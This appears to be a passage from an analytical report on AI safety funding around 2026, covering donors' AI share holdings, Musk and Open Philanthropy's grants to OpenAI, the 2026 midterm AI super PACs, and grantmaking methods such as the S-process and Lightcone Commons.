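Most of this new money is in shares of companies that build advanced AI. In the four days after Anthropic's debut, the estimated value of its fund, its employees' pledges and the match fell by $12 billion, over six times what donors may give to AI safety this year. Existing funders are exposed too, including Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. According to the Associated Press, he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

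An advantage of this exposure is that the donors will have more money if AI advances faster than expected, when the danger may come sooner. They will have less if progress stalls, but they may also need less. A donor who bought AI shares for this reason would be hedging, much as an airline does when it buys oil contracts that pay out if fuel gets expensive.

The trouble is that the other donors own the same shares. Suppose the field spends $2 billion a year, three-quarters of it from AI fortunes, and giving from those fortunes follows the share price. Suppose also that AI shares are equally likely to fall by 60% or to double. The table shows what a donor's $10 million would then achieve, measured in millions of dollars given today.

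| | Shares fall by 60% | Shares double | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field's yearly spending | $1.1 billion | $3.5 billion | – |
| $10 million kept in cash | 18.2 | 5.7 | 11.9 |
| $10 million in AI shares | 7.3 | 11.4 | 9.4 |

Cash does more good on average, even though the shares have an expected gain of 20% and the cash earns nothing, because a donor with cash still has money in a crash, when hardly anyone else does. But if a crash also halved the value of safety work, because AI was advancing more slowly, shares would do slightly better, averaging 7.5 against 7.4 for cash. The choice therefore depends on whether AI becomes less dangerous when AI shares fall.

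A serious accident could frighten investors and shrink fortunes held in AI companies just when AI safety work most needed money to respond. Competition could also destroy the companies' profits while AI systems kept getting more powerful. In either case, donors who made their fortunes in other industries, such as sport, shipping or supermarkets, would be especially useful.

Many Anthropic employees may be tempted to hold on to their shares. Transformer reported early in 2026 that buyers were struggling to find staff willing to sell, apparently because many thought the company was undervalued. But if the shares double in value, so will their colleagues' pledges. Both r and g in the timing formula would then rise, and much of the gain from waiting would disappear.

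Employees can't act on this until the lock-up ends. They could then move some of their shares into a donor-advised fund, sell them there and begin making grants, while keeping the rest in case the price rises.

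## Founding companies, investing and political spending

Rich people can also try to affect AI risk by founding companies, investing in them or paying for political campaigns. A dollar spent this way can have a larger effect than a dollar given to a research group, but it can also more easily make things worse. Elon Musk started by giving a research grant and has since tried all three.

### From a research grant to OpenAI

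In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. About 300 research teams applied for funding, and that July the institute awarded around $7 million, including roughly $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy, to 37 of them. The average grant was about $190,000. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, one of the recipients, published a mathematical account in 2016 of how a machine could learn what a person wants by working alongside them. Another recipient, Katja Grace, helped run a widely cited survey of when AI researchers expected machines to outperform people. In a second round in 2018, the institute awarded about $2 million to ten more projects.

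The gift was larger than the total donors gave to AI safety in 2017. Few other funders would have paid for this research, so the gift probably displaced very little other funding. Nobody has measured how much the gift lowered the risk, but small grants to academics were unlikely to raise the risk much.

In December 2015, Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others. He wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI says the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million, or 29% of the total. In his first court complaint, Musk claimed to have given more than $44 million.

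By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and could not raise that much as a nonprofit. According to emails that OpenAI later published, Musk wanted majority ownership and control of a new for-profit company, and then suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

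In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He set up his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

He sued OpenAI in early 2024, withdrew the case and refiled it in federal court a few months later. According to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026), he argued that OpenAI had broken the understandings on which he gave the money. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, nine jurors found that he had sued too late. The Free Press Journal gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury was only advisory, but the judge immediately accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

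The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had wronged its donors, because the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal and warned of a precedent for looting charities. He may struggle to win, because the date by which he knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued throughout that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*), which Musk denied.

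A donor should not count on the courts to keep a charity to its original purpose. In the United States, enforcement is mostly up to state attorneys general, and donors usually need a specific written restriction before they can sue. Paying in stages, as Coefficient is doing with Resolution, gives a donor more control.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. This and Musk's $38 million made up just over half of the donations OpenAI reports.

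Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected its partnership with OpenAI to achieve more than the money itself. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, hoping to strengthen OpenAI's safety work and governance. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

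Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Toner then lost her seat. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not make the decision last once the staff and the main investor opposed it.

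Critics think the grant made OpenAI look responsible and helped it recruit people who cared about safety, some of whom then made its models more capable. Defenders can point to OpenAI's safety research in those years, such as its 2017 work with DeepMind on training systems from human judgements. But the same technique later made ChatGPT useful enough to sell, which also supports the critics' view.

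The money in Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI probably mattered less than either side implies, because Microsoft's first investment came only two years later and was 33 times as large. Open Philanthropy mainly gained a board seat. The price was cheap for a seat at what became one of the most important companies in the world, and the bet looked more reasonable in 2017 than it does now. But there is little sign that the seat changed OpenAI's course for long.

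### Whether the founders sped up a race

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the launch of OpenAI had destroyed an early spirit of cooperation among AI researchers, and that nothing else Musk had done could make up for it. The companies' history gives this some support. Musk helped found OpenAI because he distrusted Google. Some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic in 2021 because they thought they could develop AI more safely. Musk then founded xAI because he distrusted OpenAI. The founders all gave the danger of AI as a reason for building it, and each new company gave the others another competitor. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to release its own chatbot.

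The usual reply is that somebody would have built these systems anyway. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had far more money and computing power than OpenAI. Chips were also getting cheaper. ChatGPT may also have done some good by alerting the public and governments while AI systems were still fairly weak. Without it, a few large companies might have made the same progress with much less scrutiny.

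This reply is stronger evidence that powerful AI was coming than that it would have come just as soon. Google had held back its own chatbots, partly to protect its reputation, and could have done so for longer without a rival. Even a year's difference matters if safety researchers would have used the time well.

Suppose, using the illustrative figures from the section on risk, that there was an 80% chance a company similar to OpenAI would have appeared anyway, and that otherwise founding OpenAI added one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. The expected increase is then 0.2 points. If each doubling of a year's spending on AI safety removes 0.5 points, donors who now spend $2 billion a year would need to add about $640 million to offset the increase, or 17 times what Musk gave. If no similar company would have appeared, they would need to add $6 billion.

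Someone who thinks that OpenAI lowered the risk can use the same numbers to conclude that Musk's $38 million was an extraordinary bargain. As with some safety research, it is uncertain whether the effect is good or bad, but the possible harm is much larger. Anyone planning to found another frontier AI company should therefore want strong evidence that it would be safer than its rivals and would not simply make them move faster. Founders of companies that sell defences, such as better computer security or faster detection of new viruses, do not need this evidence, because their companies do not compete to build frontier AI.

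### Buying a minority stake

Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, before Google bought it. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He has said that he invests partly to stay close to the people who build AI and urge them to be cautious, and partly to take the place of investors who care less about the danger. He has also admitted to doubts, telling the news site Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that Anthropic also meant proliferation.

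An investor can take another investor's place if the company can easily raise all the money it wants. Buying $10 million of new shares then displaces $10 million from someone else, so the company grows no faster but gains an owner who cares about safety. If the company is short of money, the investment speeds up its growth. Unfortunately, investors have the most influence when a company is short of money, so an investor with real influence has usually also helped the company grow.

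Owning shares does not guarantee influence. Musk was an early investor in DeepMind too, and said he wanted to keep an eye on what was happening in AI. He opposed the sale to Google and tried to arrange a rival offer, but could not stop the sale. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board as part of the deal. Google never announced who sat on it, and in 2021 it ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence.

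Companies can also sell shares that carry few rights. Court documents reported in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes and no board seat. Even with votes, Google and all the other shareholders together could not have outvoted Anthropic's founders on most matters. An early investor with a board seat, a right to internal information or a veto over a sale is in a much stronger position than someone who buys later. Anyone who buys $10 million of Anthropic's shares on the stock market today gets less than a thousandth of 1% of the company, and the money goes to the shareholder who sold them.

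Investors can give away their profits, which may be a better reason to hold AI shares than gaining influence over the companies. But owning the shares creates a conflict of interest. Someone with a large stake in an AI company may find it harder to fund a campaign for rules that would reduce the stake's value, and other people will have reason to doubt their motives.

On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a way to reduce this conflict. It invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies that it thinks will lower risks. By default, Coefficient and Good Ventures will donate all their shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its AI policy grants could affect. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects to make several such investments over the coming years but to keep grants as its main tool.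 The foundation says the investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

This seems a sensible rule. The Against Malaria Foundation has no role in AI policy, so it matters little if it now profits from AI. If $100 million of shares kept their value, the money from selling them could save about 20,000 lives at $5,000 each. The drawback is that Coefficient cannot spend the profits from a successful investment on more AI safety work. The rule also doesn't address non-financial conflicts, such as friendships with company staff or reluctance to admit that an investment was a mistake.

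### Charity and campaign money in US law

US law treats a gift to a research charity very differently from a gift meant to win an election. The table gives the main federal rules.

| Recipient | Tax deduction | What it may do in politics | Must it name its donors publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, or 501(c)(3) | Yes | Some lobbying, no support for candidates | Usually not, but private foundations must |
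| Social-welfare group, or 501(c)(4) | No | Unlimited lobbying, and some campaigning | Usually not |
| Super PAC | No | Unlimited campaigning, but no gifts to candidates and no coordinating ads with them | Yes |
| Candidate's own campaign | No | Anything lawful, but a person may give only $3,500 per election | Yes, above $200 |

Political gifts are more expensive than charitable ones because they aren't tax-deductible. For someone in the top tax bracket, a $10 million gift to a charity can reduce federal income tax by up to about $3.5 million, so it can cost as little as about $6.5 million. The same gift to a super PAC costs the full $10 million, so it has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

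US law bars foreign citizens who are not permanent US residents from spending money on US elections, which excludes Tallinn and many foreign athletes. It also bars companies with federal contracts from contributing to federal campaigns.

Campaigning must not be a social-welfare group's main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must account for less than half of the group's spending. It is not always obvious what counts as campaigning. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* gives the example of an advertisement that said New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked people to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement may not count as campaigning because it never told anyone how to vote.

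### Two networks with opposite aims

Two groups of organisations spent most of the AI money in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Its supporters argue that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that lawmakers urgently need to choose the right structure because the technology is still young but spreading quickly.

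NOTUS (2026) reports that the AI super PAC Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. According to Sataua (2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

Public First Action is a social-welfare group with three allied super PACs. It wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI unless Congress passes adequate rules of its own. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead it, told CNBC that AI has many benefits and many dangers, and that companies can't just release it "with no government concern". The group said it had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Another $20 million from Anthropic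 in July brought the total to at least $100 million.

Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two equal donations (Anthropic, 2026). Neither may be used to influence elections. Many news outlets had assumed otherwise, and Anthropic revealed the restriction on the first donation only after Transformer asked about the ban on campaign gifts by government contractors. Transformer suggested that the mistake had helped the group, because politicians and other donors thought it had more money for elections than it did.

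The restricted money can still make more campaigning possible. If less than half of a group's spending may go to campaigns, $40 million of public education allows almost $40 million of campaigning with other people's money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four candidates by March, according to Transformer.

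Both sides have commercial reasons for their views. Leading the Future's main donors own stakes in companies that would have to obey new rules. Critics of Anthropic, including David Sacks when he was the White House's AI adviser, have accused it of frightening people into supporting rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. Anthropic says governments should be able to check companies' safety claims and to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, which would restrict Anthropic too. This doesn't show that either side is insincere, but a donor without AI shares would be easier to believe.

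### The 2026 results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the state's main AI safety law, was running. The table shows Sataua's figures for this race and four that voters decided in November.

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
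|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, partly from a group that promotes data centres | – | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
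| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | – | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in New York, but perhaps not because of its money. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer whose group Encode AI campaigns for regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began. If so, the attacks may have helped make him a serious candidate. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Even if Public First's $15 million had gotten Bores elected, it might only have put a well-known champion of AI regulation in place of another supporter of it.

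In South Carolina, the money became a campaign issue, and Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Sledge suggests that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

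Spending on safe seats makes a group's record look better than it is. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI groups were modelled, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. CNBC counted 25 primary wins and one loss among the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future, with two still to face voters. But in the first twelve competitive general-election races to be called, the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine, White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

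These losses are weak evidence that the money had no effect. Democrats did very well nationally, and *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) found that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Many of those Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. The Republicans backed by Public First also did badly, although Ricketts won.

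### How much campaign money changes

Candidates who spend more tend to win more often, partly because donors like to back likely winners. Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House*, tried to remove this effect by studying pairs of candidates who ran against each other more than once, since most differences in their talent and appeal should then cancel out. Levitt found that an extra $100,000, about $250,000 in today's money, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

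South Carolina has seven House districts, so the $4.8 million for Graham was about $690,000 per district. If Levitt's result applied, that spending would have gained her at most 0.9 points. If all those voters had switched from Andrews, the gap would have narrowed by at most 1.8 points, and she lost by 4.4. This check is rough because Levitt studied candidates' own spending in older House races, and voters may react differently to spending by outside groups.

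Experiments also suggest that voters' minds are hard to change in a general election. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on methods such as door-to-door visits, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. They found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't just follow their party. This difference supports the AI groups' decision to put most of their money into primaries, even though the most expensive primary went badly for Public First.

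Campaign money may also work without changing any votes. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. When the group revealed that the supporters were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend. A large campaign fund can also frighten politicians it never targets. White thinks much of the crypto industry's power came from this fear, and that the losses in November have weakened it. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia made AI super PAC money a campaign issue and still won his June race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

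Musk spent $446 million on the midterms, nearly 12 times what he gave OpenAI. *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026), a very hostile commentary, reports that his candidates won only one of 21 races. That is a poor return, even in a bad year for Republicans. A smaller donor who cares about AI policy would do better to look for a close primary with little outside money, where one candidate would work hard on AI safety and the other would oppose it.

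## Who decides where the money goes

Donors who fund research instead of companies or campaigns have to pick the recipients themselves or trust somebody else to do it. Their method affects how quickly the money reaches recipients, how much of it goes on overheads and how much control the donors keep.

### Ways to turn money into grants

The table divides the amount each funder may give in 2026 by its full-time AI safety staff, using Manifund's estimates of both.

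| Method | Example | Staff | Expected giving | Giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Schmidt Sciences | 2 | $20 million | $10 million |
| Adviser | Coefficient Giving | 75 | $1 billion | $13 million |
| Adviser | Longview Philanthropy | 18 | $200 million | $11 million |
| Pooled fund | Astralis Foundation | 12 | $100 million | $8 million |
| Pooled fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 1 | $40 million | $40 million |
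| Panel of evaluators | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 10 | $64 million | $6 million |
| Panel of evaluators | Lightcone Commons | 2 | $45 million | $23 million |
| Regranting | Manifund | 2 | $8 million | $4 million |

The last column is a poor measure of efficiency. Coefficient's staff also recruit founders and plan strategy, and the figures for the two panels leave out the part-time evaluators who make most of the funding decisions.

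Donors keep the most control by hiring their own grantmakers. If each costs $300,000 a year, as in the break-even rule, two would use 6% of a $10 million annual budget. For a larger donor, the share could be much smaller. Each investigator on Coefficient's technical team placed about $47 million in 2025, and $300,000 is 0.6% of that. The main difficulty is finding grantmakers, because there are so few of them.

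An adviser does that search for the donor. Longview designs a giving plan for each major client and then recommends grants. Coefficient is expanding its advisory work and put a new managing director in charge of it in October 2026. The donor can reject a recommendation, but mostly sees the projects the adviser puts forward. Two donors with the same adviser may make similar grants.

Donors to a pooled fund give up the choice of individual grants. Astralis combines money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. Some pools have very few staff. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund with the equivalent of about one full-time worker, and the fund has made over 150 grants since September 2023. Such a fund moves fast and costs little to run, but it relies heavily on one person's judgement.

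In regranting, a donor gives several people a budget each to spend as they see fit. Manifund's regrantors can get money to a project within days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has around 40 "speculators", who each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants. A regrantor can back an odd idea that a committee would reject, but one person's mistake is also enough to produce a bad grant.

Open calls find people whom the donor's friends and advisers don't know, but applicants do much of the work. A project called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million and funded 33 of them. If each application took a day, applicants spent about two and a half working years in total. A short form takes much less time. Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for work on what countries other than the United States and China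 can do about AI. Applications should take less than an hour, and the foundation promised final decisions within eight weeks. Applicants to other funders can wait longer. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls in May and planned to decide in the summer, but had announced no winners by November.

With a prize, the donor pays only after somebody has done the work, so the donor doesn't have to guess who will succeed. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, has paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. But people need money to live on before they win. The Survival and Flourishing Fund will therefore consider grants to help people prepare for the laboratory inspections that Tallinn's prize is meant to reward.

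### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". A company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), runs it for the donors. The steps below combine the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) with details of how an earlier round worked:

1. The fund recruits evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. In 2025 six of them served in a main track, three in a track for projects that promote fairness and three in a track for projects that promote freedom.
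2. Applicants ask for a speculation grant. If a speculator approves one, the evaluators in every track can consider the project.
3. For each project, an evaluator states what the first dollar would be worth, how much money the project could use, and how quickly the value of a dollar falls in between. The result is a curve of marginal utility, meaning the value of each further dollar.
4. The evaluators meet, argue about the projects on which they differ most, and revise their curves.
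5. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, which state how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
6. An algorithm gives the evaluators turns. At each turn, an evaluator's curves assign a small sum, such as $1,000, to whichever project that evaluator now values most, counting the money it has already received from everyone.
7. The funder looks at the results, can see how they would change with more trust in one evaluator or another, and makes final adjustments.

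Suppose a funder has $600,000 to divide between a laboratory and a campaign. Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, estimate the value per dollar of each successive $100,000 given to either one.

| | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on the laboratory | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana on the campaign | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben on the laboratory | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben on the campaign | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

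The funder trusts them equally, so they take turns allocating $100,000. Ana goes first and picks the laboratory. Ben rates the first $100,000 for the laboratory at 7 and the first $100,000 for the campaign at 6, but Ana has already given the laboratory its first $100,000. He rates its second $100,000 at only 4, so he picks the campaign. They make the same choices in the next two rounds, and each project ends up with $300,000. If the funder trusts Ana twice as much and gives her two turns for each of Ben's, the laboratory gets $400,000 and the campaign $200,000.

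The order of turns matters here because the sums are large. If Ben went first, the laboratory would get $400,000 even with equal trust. With turns of $1,000, who goes first would hardly matter.

Averaging the two evaluators' curves and spending the money accordingly would also give the laboratory $400,000. The campaign does better under separate turns because Ben likes it and Ana can't vote it down. The fund's 2025 recommendations for MIRI show the same effect. Of the $1.607 million total, $1.561 million came from the three evaluators in the freedom track and $46,000 from the six in the main track. The fund does give some weight to averages, through a simulated evaluator called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which allocated $3.58 million of that year's $34.33 million.

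Applicants have some reason to exaggerate how much they need. If the value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line to zero at the amount needed, then after the first $100,000 it has fallen by half for a project that can use $200,000, but by only a tenth for one that claims to need $1 million. Evaluators who notice the exaggeration can correct for it by changing the shape of the curve.

In 2025 the fund also began offering applicants a better score if they took some of their money as a matching pledge, which pays out only when other people give. This was partly to help groups depend less on one donor. Matching pledges made up about 28% of the total.

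### The 2026 round and its problems

In its main round for 2026, the fund recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, according to Manifund. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of this and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The total was more than twice the upper end of the fund's estimate of $14–28 million.

The split between tracks also differed from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's plan. The freedom track directed $31.22 million, nearly half of the round, although the fund had planned $2–4 million for it. The main track directed $13.49 million, within the planned $10–20 million. If the tracks had the same numbers of evaluators as in 2025, each freedom evaluator directed over $10 million on average, and each main-track evaluator a little over $2 million. The funders may have trusted the freedom evaluators more, or those evaluators may have thought that more projects could use large sums. Either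 way, a few part-time evaluators had as much influence over the field as a medium-sized foundation.

SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted in September that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC also declined to pass on some grants that evaluators had recommended. It said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October the fund withdrew its recommendation for one researcher over public statements it found objectionable, after part of the money had gone out.

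There is a good reason to give somebody the power to refuse funding. If a harmful project has a 5% chance of looking good to any given evaluator, and twelve evaluators judge it independently, there is a 46% chance that at least one will want to fund it. Discussion among the evaluators should lower that chance, but not if they all lack the same piece of information.

Nine other organisations agreed to advise SFC on 30 to 35 disputed grants, giving a positive opinion, a negative opinion or an abstention on each, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). Four let SFC name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research group FAR AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. SFC says it doesn't have to follow their advice. Early messages to the evaluators had described the panel as able to veto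 grants, which SFC now calls a miscommunication.

The panel's members have useful knowledge because they work in the areas that the disputed grants would support, but they may also compete with the applicants for money. Three of the four named members were recommended about $2 million in the 2025 round. SFC usually tells evaluators how many opinions were positive or negative, but it keeps each group's answers private so that members can speak freely. Applicants therefore can't tell whether a rival opposed them. SFC could reduce the problem by barring members from judging close competitors and by telling rejected applicants the main objection.

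### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons copies most of the S-process but differs in who has power and how fast it works. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs the discussion site LessWrong, launched it in July 2026. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, he promises that funders keep full control of their money and that there are "no vetoes or constraints" on what the evaluators recommend. A donor who worries about harmful grants therefore has to check the recommended grants personally or choose cautious evaluators.

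Donors can join without promising any money and leave at any time. They can follow one evaluator, follow several, pick projects themselves or bring in their own evaluators. This makes the platform attractive to someone who wants to learn before giving much, though it asks donors to see some realistic chance of giving $50,000 in the coming round.

The platform charges 3% and the evaluators receive another 2%, with discounts for very large donors. On a gift of $6 million, the full fee is $300,000, the same as the assumed cost of one grantmaker. The platform is cheaper than hiring someone for smaller gifts, but a good employee may be the better deal for larger ones. The 2% also gives evaluators a reason to recommend spending money rather than holding it back. At the full rate, the 15 evaluators in the first round would earn an average of $60,000 each from the expected $45 million.

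The main attraction of Lightcone Commons is speed. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund took over five months from its application deadline to its announcement. Lightcone Commons planned to make recommendations about two months after its first deadline, and it hopes to hold monthly rounds in 2027 and cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. It also lets some people make immediate grants, which the next round reimburses. By 1 November, Lightcone Commons seemed to have told some applicants the outcome but had published no results.

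In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the platform a strong version of "an urgently needed and excellent idea". He has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times and is also one for Lightcone Commons, so his praise is informed, but he earns fees from the platform. Nate Soares of MIRI has also served both, and Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both. Because the two share many of the same people, Lightcone Commons is likely to repeat some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's mistakes.

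### When a few donors shape a field

Coefficient expects to supply over half of this year's money, so its opinions affect which research gets done. Young researchers who want jobs will tend to study what the main funder likes, and questions it finds boring may go unstudied.

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a "tight circle" of donors linked to effective altruism pays for many of the programmes that train alignment researchers. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area also tend to have close friends and partners among their colleagues or at the leading AI companies. The article gives mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings, as an example of how a few ideas can dominate such a field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in this work misguided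 and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Other academics complained that newcomers kept rediscovering methods that already existed in the academics' own field.

Hendrycks runs a competing organisation, and other people in the field think highly of interpretability. Close ties also help people share results and start projects quickly. For years few universities took the subject seriously, so donors were not pushing academics out of the field. But now that university departments are interested, there is less excuse for funding mainly friends of friends.

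Coefficient Giving accepts much of the criticism. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published in October 2025 when the organization was still called Open Philanthropy, argued that new donors could build a more effective coalition behind the work. Coefficient admitted that it provided a large share of the field's funding and asked others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

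The arithmetic supports this request. If the only funder wrongly rejects 30% of good projects, those projects get nothing. If three funders have that error rate but judge independently, all three reject only 2.7% of good projects. The gain disappears if the new funders copy Coefficient or hire it to advise them. More funders also make it more likely that a harmful project gets money. If each funder wrongly approves 5% of harmful projects, the chance that at least one approves a given harmful project rises from 5% with one funder to 14% with three independent funders.

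PauseAI US campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, accused Coefficient of not funding the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", Transformer reports. The suspicion is understandable, because Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

A refusal is weak evidence of a motive, though. Coefficient may think that protests achieve little per dollar, or that they make politicians less willing to listen to other groups. It also pays for some scrutiny of AI companies. It is the main funder of Transformer, which published Elmore's accusation, and supports Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's agents. But scrutinising a company's safety is different from asking it to stop building AI, so these grants don't fully rebut her accusation.

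Tallinn is a better test of whether a donor who owns AI shares can support strict limits on AI, and he does support them. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, yet his stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches. MIRI, which wants an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, was among the fund's largest recipients in 2025. A stake in Anthropic may still make such grants rarer among donors who are less worried than Tallinn.

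### When AI money pays for checking AI companies

The safety policy Anthropic announced in February 2026 recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. These reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

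In medical research, studies sponsored by a drug or device maker were 34% more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions, according to a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. A gift from an employee is less direct than company sponsorship, and an employee who has sold all their shares gains nothing from a favourable report. But the nonprofit may still go easy on the company because it hopes for another gift next year from employees who like working there.

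The organisations that might receive this money have very different rules. The table shows what Transformer reported in March 2026 and, for Astralis, what Manifund reports.

| Organisation | Work | Takes money from AI companies? | Takes money from their staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests AI models | No | Not from executives, or from people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI | Collects data on AI progress | Yes | – |
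| Astralis | Funds AI safety work, mainly in Europe and Asia | Not from major ones | No |
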